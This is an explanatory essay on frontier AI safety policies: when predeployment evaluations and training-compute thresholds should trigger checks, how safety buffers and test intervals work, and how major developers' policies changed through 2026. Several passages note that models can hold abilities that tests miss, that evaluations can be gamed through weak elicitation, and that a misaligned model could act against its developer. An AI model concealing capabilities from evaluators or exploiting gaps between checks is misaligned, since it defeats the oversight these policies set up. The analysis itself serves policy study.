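# When a frontier AI policy should require safety checks and safeguards: predeployment evaluations and training-compute thresholds

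## What a frontier AI policy can require, and what can set a requirement off

A frontier AI policy is a corporate or legal document that sets out how developers of the most capable AI models must assess and manage severe risks. Companies call theirs scaling policies, preparedness frameworks or safety frameworks. Legislatures write statutes, and officials fill in the detail in codes of practice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three dangers that came up most often were help with building biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

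A rule about any of these dangers sets out what the developer must do and the trigger, which is the event, date or measured quantity that makes the step due. Much of the argument over frontier AI policy concerns two triggers. One is the approach of a model's release, which calls for a predeployment evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before outside users get the model. The other is the amount of computing power used in training.

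### One model, from plan to update

Developers can't test a model before it exists, but they decide long beforehand how much computing power to use, which data to train on and when to start. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts that a company could report at this stage, including the expected training dates, amount of computing and capability level, and whether that level comes near a risk threshold. In *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), the UK government also suggests that developers evaluate earlier or similar models as a proxy and look at how their dangerous abilities grow with size.

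In the next stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

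A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP here is a count, though elsewhere the same letters often stand for operations per second. For example, a training run on 30,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), uses about 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to an estimate from the same international report, relayed by the law blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

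During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and can test it while training continues. The UK government suggests choosing in advance which checkpoints to test, both to catch unwelcome abilities and to check the forecasts made at the planning stage. The results can inform a decision to pause or change the run. From this stage on, someone could also steal the model by copying its weights, whether or not the developer ever meant to release it.

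Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. The developer trains it further on selected examples, rewards good answers, and usually alternates between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Engineers then add content filters, a chat window, and scaffolding, which is code that lets the model plan, use tools and work through many steps. Bengio and colleagues say post-training needs only moderate compute, but they find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this stage, and from extra computation while the model is in use, rather than from size alone. A test at the end of pretraining may therefore understate what the model can do by the time it is released.

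Companies often use a new model for real work internally before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released. Internal use can differ a good deal from customers' later use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences: the company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access, and use it for high-stakes work. Outsiders learn about internal deployment only when the company chooses to tell them. A test required "before release" can therefore come after months of real use, unless the policy counts internal deployment as release. Lawyers have not settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as an open question.

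Public release comes next. A company can give a few customers access, open the model to everyone through an app or programming interface, connect it to the internet and other tools, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot take back published weights. The UK government recommends the most extensive testing, with outside evaluators, at the end of training and before release, because the results can still inform irreversible decisions. After release, the company keeps training the model on new data and giving it new tools, and each large update can make earlier tests obsolete. The government therefore also recommends testing again at regular intervals for as long as the model is in use.

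### Requirements and triggers

Debate about these checks often conflates what a developer must do with what triggers the requirement. The requirement itself can be procedural or substantive. A procedural requirement is a duty to carry out a step, such as testing or reporting, whatever the result. A substantive requirement sets what must be in place or what the developer must not exceed. A company can meet a testing requirement in full even if the tests show that its model is dangerous, and still fail a substantive requirement.

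Either sort of requirement can go with any sort of trigger, which gives eight combinations.

| Trigger | Procedural requirement | Substantive requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Test the model for dangerous capabilities before its public release. | Have monitoring in place before staff use the model for real work. |
| A date | Repeat the tests every six months. | Bring security up to a named standard by 1 January, whatever the models can do by then. |
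| An amount of compute | Test and report every model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train. | Train no model above 10^26 FLOP. |
| A measured capability | Run a full evaluation if a quick test cannot rule out a dangerous ability. | Withhold a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until safeguards prevent that use. |

The bottom row depends on a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, sets a fairly precise threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it when it can solve, half of the time, offensive hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it to outside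 users, the company must also check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking functions and watch for criminal use. The model's capability therefore determines which safeguards the company needs, while the timing of development and release determines when they must be ready.

The phrase "before developing" creates a difficulty because a developer cannot measure the abilities of a model it has not yet trained. To have the security in place on time, the developer must rely on something else, such as a forecast, tests on an earlier model or checkpoint, or the planned amount of compute.

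Measuring capability takes work even when the model is finished. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. Without it, a test can give a falsely low result. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still have the harmful knowledge, and somebody may later find a prompt that brings it out. METR describes the usual remedies, which are to train a version of the model that does not refuse, train it further on the task in question, and let it run code or search the web. Some ability may still stay hidden, so the UK government proposes "intentionally lower buffer thresholds" that trigger action early. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers action and the level that is actually dangerous. For instance, a developer that considers the ability to solve eight-hour hacking problems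 dangerous might act once a model can solve two-hour ones.

The compute row of the table matters most for the dispute over evaluations and compute thresholds. A policy can attach very different requirements to the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It might require a test and a report, which take some staff time and perhaps cause a delay. It might instead require a security standard that takes a year of engineering to reach, or forbid the training run altogether. People who agree on the threshold can therefore disagree about what it should trigger, and someone who opposes a ban at 10^26 FLOP may not object to a test there.

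An evaluation can be both a requirement and a trigger, because a policy can order the developer to run it and a bad score can bring safeguards into force. This makes it easy to use compute and evaluations in sequence. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler discuss compute as an "initial filter" in regulation. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance, easily if imperfectly. METR's example framework includes such a sequence. The developer runs light, perhaps automated, tests whenever effective compute (a measure explained below) doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before new teams get access, the model receives new tools or it runs important internal operations. The developer then runs a full assessment before the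 model goes on the market, and whenever the light tests or other evidence indicate a material change.

So evaluations and compute thresholds are only partly alternatives. Policy writers do have to choose whether to hold the first serious test at release or at some point during training. They also have to choose whether to require an expensive safeguard only after a worrying test result or for every model above a certain size, including those that would have passed.

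### Fixed thresholds and relative intervals

A policy can use compute as a trigger in two ways. A compute threshold is a fixed amount, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which duties apply. A compute interval requires a new check each time compute has grown by a set factor since the last full check.

Intervals normally use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP with it count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The adjustment puts old and new models on one scale, but it requires estimating how much better the new method is, whereas developers can calculate raw FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

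Suppose a developer ran its last full check on a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and its policy requires another at every fourfold increase. The next check is due at 4 × 2 × 10^25 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer tests exactly on schedule, later checks follow at 3.2 × 10^26 and 1.28 × 10^27. The model from the previous paragraph, with 3 × 10^25 raw FLOP but 9 × 10^25 of effective compute, is due for a check under the fourfold rule but is well below a fixed threshold of 10^26 raw FLOP. Once a model passes that fixed threshold, the threshold by itself doesn't require another test before training compute grows tenfold.

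The factor determines how often the developer tests. If a check is due each time effective compute grows by a factor of k, total growth by a factor of G leads to log G / log k checks, rounded down. Hundredfold growth therefore leads to six checks if k is two, as in METR's example, three if k is four, and two if k is six. Company policies have used factors of four and six. This count does not capture some gains. In a clause that METR quotes, Anthropic also required a check after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work, because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements.

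### Where these policies came from

The idea of making further development depend on tests for dangerous capabilities came from METR, which in 2023 was still ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It published the proposal on 26 September, after consulting with several parties. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's own policy, the first from any company, to a week earlier, 19 September 2023. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), credited the Alignment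 Research Center with the idea in his *prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*. He said that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. The company would test for those capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The first policy thus used compute to schedule the tests, whose results determined the safeguards required.

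Other companies followed at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. The text does not mention an amount of compute. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training",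 so only the assessment before deployment was a firm commitment, and each company could judge when an earlier one was appropriate. By December 2025, METR counted four further signatories and twelve published policies.

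## Arguments from regulatory design: what a good trigger has to do

A good trigger meets four criteria. It fires before the danger arrives, with enough time for the required check or safeguard to help. It is cheap to measure. It is hard to evade, whether by hiding the facts or by arranging the work so that the trigger never applies. It rarely causes false alarms, which cost money and make people lose patience with the rule.

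*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, compares thresholds by similar criteria: when a quantity first becomes measurable, how easily the developer can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold can do well on all three and still apply to the wrong models, so it also needs to be checked for false alarms.

| Trigger | Fires before the danger | Cheap to measure | Hard to dodge | Seldom fires for nothing |
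|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | In time for misuse by customers, too late for theft or internal use | Yes | Partly | No |
| Date | Only by luck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes for raw FLOP, less so for effective compute | Partly | No |
| Measured capability | Only if testing starts during training | No | Not if developers test themselves | Yes |

Triggers differ most in their timing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contrasts aircraft, whose safety risks begin when they start flying, with AI systems, which can pose risks while still in training. A test at release comes too late for those risks, but early enough to keep a dangerous product from customers. Planned compute is the only measure of the model itself that developers know before a training run begins. Tests on fixed dates can catch slow improvements that no single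 event marks, but the dates are unrelated to what a developer is doing, so a three-month training run can start and finish between two half-yearly tests.

Measuring capability is expensive, and the result is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, so evaluators may instead ask the model multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen.

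A company can't conceal a public release, but it can evade a trigger based on release by calling a new model an update or keeping it in-house. Although computing on this scale leaves bills and chip orders that an outsider could in principle check, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* still treats evasion as a serious problem. For example, a rule that counts only pretraining gives developers a reason to move work into later stages. Capability tests are even easier to game, because a developer can get a reassuring score by putting little effort into elicitation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) endorses a remedy from the UK government, which is to define thresholds specifically enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

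Compute thresholds do worst at avoiding false alarms, and they also miss models they should catch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pretraining compute, an early yardstick for deciding which models to regulate, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. The paper defines frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. This standard rises as the field advances, unlike a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

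False alarms matter more when the requirement they trigger is more burdensome. Suppose ten models cross a compute threshold and one of them is dangerous. If the threshold triggers a two-week test, developers spend 18 weeks in total on unnecessary tests. If it triggers a year of security engineering, they spend nine years on unnecessary work. Compute is therefore a much better trigger for a test than for a burdensome safeguard or a ban.

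### Spacing checks through a training run

When a policy uses compute intervals to get early warning, the checks come further apart as a steady training run proceeds. Suppose a run will use 64 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, spread evenly over 96 days. It matches the old model's compute after 1.5 days. If the policy requires a check at every k-fold increase, the nth check falls on day 1.5 × kⁿ.

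| Interval | Days on which checks fall | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 48 days |
| Fourfold | 6, 24, 96 | 72 days |
| Sixfold | 9, 54 | 45 days, then 42 days with no check at the end |

The checks cluster in the first weeks, when the model is weakest, and become less frequent as it grows stronger. Even the twofold rule, with six checks, has none between the halfway point and the end of the run. Under the sixfold rule, the next check would fall on day 324, after the run ends, so the finished model goes unchecked, with about 1.8 times the compute of the last tested checkpoint.

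The fourfold rule requires a check of the finished model only because 64 is a power of four. A developer that stopped on day 95 would not have to run any checks after day 24. So a policy that uses intervals also needs a check at the end of the run, however much compute was used. That check should come after post-training, so that it covers the gains from that stage. Campos and colleagues would also set a fixed time between evaluations, to catch later improvements.

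### The size of the safety buffer

Between checks, the developer relies on the last evaluation the model passed. That result can go out of date because training continues and because people find better ways to use the model. Suppose the model passed at effective compute C and will have k times as much by the next check. Suppose also that better prompts and tools add as much ability in that time as a g-fold increase in training compute would. The result then holds until the next check only if a model at C × k × g, tested with today's methods, would still be safe.

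With fourfold intervals between tests and a fivefold gain from elicitation, the buffer has to be 4 × 5 = 20-fold. If models become dangerous at 2 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, the alarm must go off at the level of ability that models reach at 10^26. The fivefold elicitation gain, g, is an assumption that experiments can refine. More frequent testing reduces only the factor that comes from the interval. Twofold intervals would reduce the buffer to tenfold, and even continuous testing would leave it at fivefold.

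The formula also leaves out the time a check takes. Suppose that in the 96-day run each check takes two weeks and training continues meanwhile. The developer then has to rely on the day 6 pass until the results of the day 24 check arrive on day 38. By then compute has grown 6.3-fold since day 6, and the buffer needs to be about 32-fold. The developer can avoid the larger buffer by pausing the run for each check, but then it pays for idle chips.

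Turning a buffer into a test score is harder than working out its size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes current practice as setting the buffer in effective compute or in months, then choosing a pass condition that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. This requires tests that detect gradual progress, plus a forecast of how scores rise with compute. How many months a buffer lasts also depends on how fast the field advances. A twentyfold buffer in effective compute lasts about 16 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but about eight months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

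If a policy mentions a buffer without giving its size, outsiders cannot do this arithmetic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 10% for evaluation frequency because the framework mentions a safety buffer but does not define it or explain what determines how often tests run.

Developers also rely on the buffer when they discover that a test missed an ability. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the company's earlier policy for a released model that turns out to be able to pass the danger tests. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses, but it expected that the buffer would usually mean it did not need to withdraw the model. That is reasonable only if the original buffer was wide enough to cover the ability the tests missed.

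### Compute as a filter, capability as a trigger

Since no trigger passes all four tests, one option is to use each for a different purpose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out the best-known version of this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They start with what a regulator ultimately cares about, which is risk (the likelihood and severity of harm). Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who can use the model and how well society is prepared. Compute is a proxy for capability, so it is a less direct proxy for risk. But the more closely a measure tracks risk, the harder it is to take.

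Koessler and colleagues therefore give each type of threshold a different role. A compute threshold is an initial filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. A capability threshold is the key trigger for further safeguards, including fast responses such as a pause. A risk threshold limits the harm a model may cause, for instance by capping how many percentage points it may add to the probability of a given cyberattack. They consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis.

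Other industries use such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. But AI developers have no comparable accident record from which to estimate the odds.

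For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company first chooses a limit on risk, then models how an ability could lead to harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This could loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues find that companies mostly consider whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and neglect how likely that is. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide later that a bad result was acceptable. But it gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

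The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, ranks the options in much the same way. Compute thresholds are easy to understand and measure, but they may miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large, harmless ones, so the brief considers them "at best" an initial filter. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to social harm but are the hardest to apply. The brief regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, an approach taken from Meta in which the developer names outcomes it will not tolerate, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable any of them.

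This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the brief largely repeats an existing argument. It takes its account of risk thresholds from Koessler and colleagues and the idea of the initial filter from Heim and Koessler. Members of the organization that published it also have an interest in the answer, since compute thresholds would bind them regardless of their test results. The reasoning still holds up regardless of that interest, because it rests on what each quantity can and cannot measure. The brief leaves open how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and how to combine the different kinds of threshold.

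### Rules, standards and management plans

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or official settles much of a standard's content afterwards, when applying it. "Test every model above 10^26 FLOP" is a rule, and "test whenever the model has changed materially" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily work out what it requires of them.

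Rules are worth writing when the same question comes up often, because lawmakers have to write them only once. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, which favours standards over rules for the content of a safety test. But a rule is better suited to the timing of the test, because a developer planning a training run needs to know beforehand whether a check will be due. A vague trigger would also let the developer avoid the check by deciding that nothing material has changed.

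Regulators can also require companies to plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Technology-based regulation prescribes how the firm acts, such as which filter to install. Performance-based regulation limits what it puts out, such as how much a factory may emit. Management-based regulation makes the firm study its own hazards and plan procedures to control them. This suits industries like frontier AI, where officials can't easily measure the harm and where firms differ or technology keeps changing, so neither a limit nor a prescribed method would work well.

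American chemical safety rules combine precise triggers with open-ended duties. After a 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress ordered new rules for firms that hold more than a specified amount of certain dangerous chemicals. The resulting 1992 rule requires each firm to analyse what could go wrong in its own processes, write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years. The rule therefore specifies which firms are covered and how often checks recur, but leaves each firm to work out its safeguards. The quantity of a chemical is probably a better guide to danger than training compute is, so the analogy supports this structure more than it supports any particular compute threshold.

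Firms may not follow the plans they write. Coglianese and Lazer reason that a firm will plan unprompted if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost of planning, and will carry out the plan if doing so is profitable. Massachusetts, for instance, required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to act on their plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some projects. When safety costs a firm more than the firm gains, which they think is the most likely case, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Withholding a finished AI model would often cost the developer more than it gains, so a regulator would have to enforce both.

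Requiring firms only to carry out the plans they make can backfire, because they may avoid making plans they would have to carry out. Capability triggers have the same weakness. If a bad score brings burdensome safeguards and the developer decides when and how thoroughly to test, it has an incentive not to test thoroughly. The requirement to test must therefore depend on something other than the score, such as training compute, a date or a release.

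Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can bring improvements, but probably not large or reliable enough to make the strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this thinking to frontier AI. They recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build expertise in government. They think the regime should then probably become more rule-based over time. They make seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still new, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge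 from the public interest, so the proposal depends on close oversight. A government that can't provide it has more reason to start with rules. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the outset. The timing of tests looks like a good candidate.

### Work before the final training run

In their framework for the nonprofit SaferAI, Campos and colleagues propose doing most risk work before the final training run, earlier than either a release test or a compute interval would require. They give two reasons. Strong security and other containment measures take a long time to build, and work done alongside research, well before launch, is less exposed to commercial pressure to cut corners to meet a release date.

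In the planning phase, the developer would decide how much risk is tolerable, model the routes to harm, and set thresholds that pair a measurable sign of danger with the level of protection it requires. In the paper's invented example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage below 1%. The developer would then use scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to forecast which danger signs the new model will reach, and prepare the protections in advance. During the training and predeployment phases, it would take the measurements and run an open-ended search for unexpected risks. If the developer can't reach the required protection, it must pause development.

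Forecasts are appealing largely because they let a developer change its plans while doing so is still cheap. By the time a model fails a test at the end of training, the developer has already spent the compute and may have announced a launch. But a forecast can be wrong, and Campos and colleagues still want repeated testing during training to check it.

Their demand for numbers is more contentious. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that well-grounded estimates may be impossible until dangerous systems exist, and that mature risk management could take decades. He would rather have companies adopt rough commitments now and revise them often, much as they release and improve their products. He thinks critics should worry less about the lack of rigour than about whether companies keep revising their frameworks and eventually resolve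 the open questions. This is an objection to waiting for precise thresholds. The case for early work still holds, because even a rough limit on the next training run is more useful before the run than after it. Karnofsky's approach also has to manage the risk that a company will revise a commitment because it has become inconvenient.

### Expert opinion in 2023

Before any company had published such a policy, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The following results bear most on timing.

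| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Strongly agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | 92% | 1.90 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 86% | 1.88 |
| Keep testing after deployment | 97% | 78% | 1.73 |
| Assess risks before training | 94% | 78% | 1.65 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | 75% | 1.61 |
| Increase the compute of the largest runs only gradually | 80% | 39% | 1.16 |
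| Treat significant updates like new models | 80% | 45% | 1.14 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 78% | 37% | 1.06 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 78% | 28% | 0.97 |

Support for checks before release was almost unanimous, and support for assessment before training was nearly as high. Support was weaker for the two practices tied to compute and weakest for treating internal use like public release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents were unsure which state body the registration question meant, so its low score does not necessarily reflect doubts about compute as a measure. Academics gave registration an average score of 1.64 and company staff gave it 0.87, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

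The researchers chose the sample for its expertise in AI safety and governance, and about half the respondents worked at AI companies. The statements were also deliberately abstract and didn't mention drawbacks or how soon companies should act, which probably raised agreement with all of them. Respondents didn't have to choose between an evaluation at release and one during training, so the survey can't show which they would have given up.

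## What company policies specify, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three detailed company policies. Each originally tied some testing to growth in effective compute, but by mid-2026 none still did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a fourfold interval, but version 3.4 (2026) has no such interval. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a twofold interval, which does not appear in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), or in a newer companion document, *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind began with a sixfold interval in May 2024, but under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) it assesses a new model before the first release to outside users.

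| Company | Version | Trigger | Required step | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Test for dangerous capabilities | Pause if the next level of safeguards is not ready |
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Full assessment, ideally within about a month | Stronger safeguards unless the model is clearly below the threshold; otherwise restrict use and training |
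| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months; release of a much more capable model; finding that an internal model poses much greater risk | Publish a risk report, or an analysis of the single model | Explain the decision to proceed; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | Beta (December 2023) | More than twofold growth in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Test for dangerous capabilities | No release above "medium" remaining risk; no further development above "high" |
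| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold | Automated tests, then deeper study if needed | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" |
| OpenAI | Governance framework (May 2026) | Deployment; six months for the most capable models | Test before deployment; decide every six months whether to update the model's report | No deployment while the remaining risk is too high |
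| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (May 2024) | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Early warning tests | Write a response plan |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | First external deployment; later versions with gains that could undermine the case for safety | Full capability assessment | Safeguards and internal approval before external deployment |

### Anthropic's intervals, 2023 to 2025

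Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, the buffer left room for better prompts and tools to add only as much ability as a further 1.5-fold increase would (6 ÷ 4). The promise to pause that Amodei described at the 2023 summit covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic called its graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

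In October 2024, version 2 extended the testing interval from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, the shorter schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because it did not think the science of evaluations could yet support a precise figure. And it stopped specifying its tests in advance for the board to approve, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

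By version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed and, if so, conducted a full assessment. A model qualified if it was four times ahead in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise the policy required no further testing, so a model that was 3.9 times ahead, with five months of accumulated improvements, could be released to customers without a full assessment unless the officer ordered one.

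Anthropic applied the fourfold rule to test results, not to the amount of compute used in training. Under its definition, a fourfold increase in effective compute is the improvement in performance that four times the training compute would have brought. Suppose that quadrupling the compute of earlier models raises their score on coding and science tests from 50% to 60%. A new model that scores 60% then counts as a fourfold increase over one that scored 50%, however much compute its training took. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

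For the full assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, test the model, try to get as much capability out of it as a realistic attacker could, and make an informal forecast of how far its scores would rise before the next round of testing. If the company could not show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would treat the model as having reached it. An inconclusive result led to stronger safeguards, which gave Anthropic a reason to test well, but a dangerous model with a falsely low score would still have passed.

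Anthropic wanted to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of the fourfold mark, and training could continue in the meantime. In the 96-day run considered earlier, the model reaches the fourfold mark on day 6. By day 36, it has six times as much effective compute as the checkpoint the company uses to make its decision.

Version 2.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any other model that had become as capable as that one until Anthropic had security that could stop most attackers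 other than states. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

### Anthropic's risk reports from 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this cycle of tests and safeguards with a cycle of published reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models and some of its internal ones; a new model doesn't by itself require a new report. Each report covers test results, safeguards, the estimated remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk.

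Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Under version 3.4, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either from automating research or from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) in a position to do serious damage.

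The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be well after staff begin using the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, after three months of use. Anthropic can keep using the model throughout. Version 3.0 had a wider trigger that also covered internal models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The narrower trigger makes sense as far as customers are concerned, since they can't misuse a model they don't have, but someone could still steal the model and misuse it.

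Anthropic still has to test the models that a risk report covers. But version 3 of its policy covers models in use and does not require a test at any set point in a training run. Anthropic would therefore find an unexpectedly dangerous checkpoint only through tests it chose to run.

### The dispute over unilateral commitments

The 2026 rewrite also ended Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic described this as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever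 others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also wait if all the competitors with such models can make similarly strong arguments and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

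None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic's argument is about that situation, which is probably also when the public would most want somebody to slow down. In the promises to delay, "highly capable" refers only to the automation of AI research, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon but didn't meet the research threshold would not trigger either promise.

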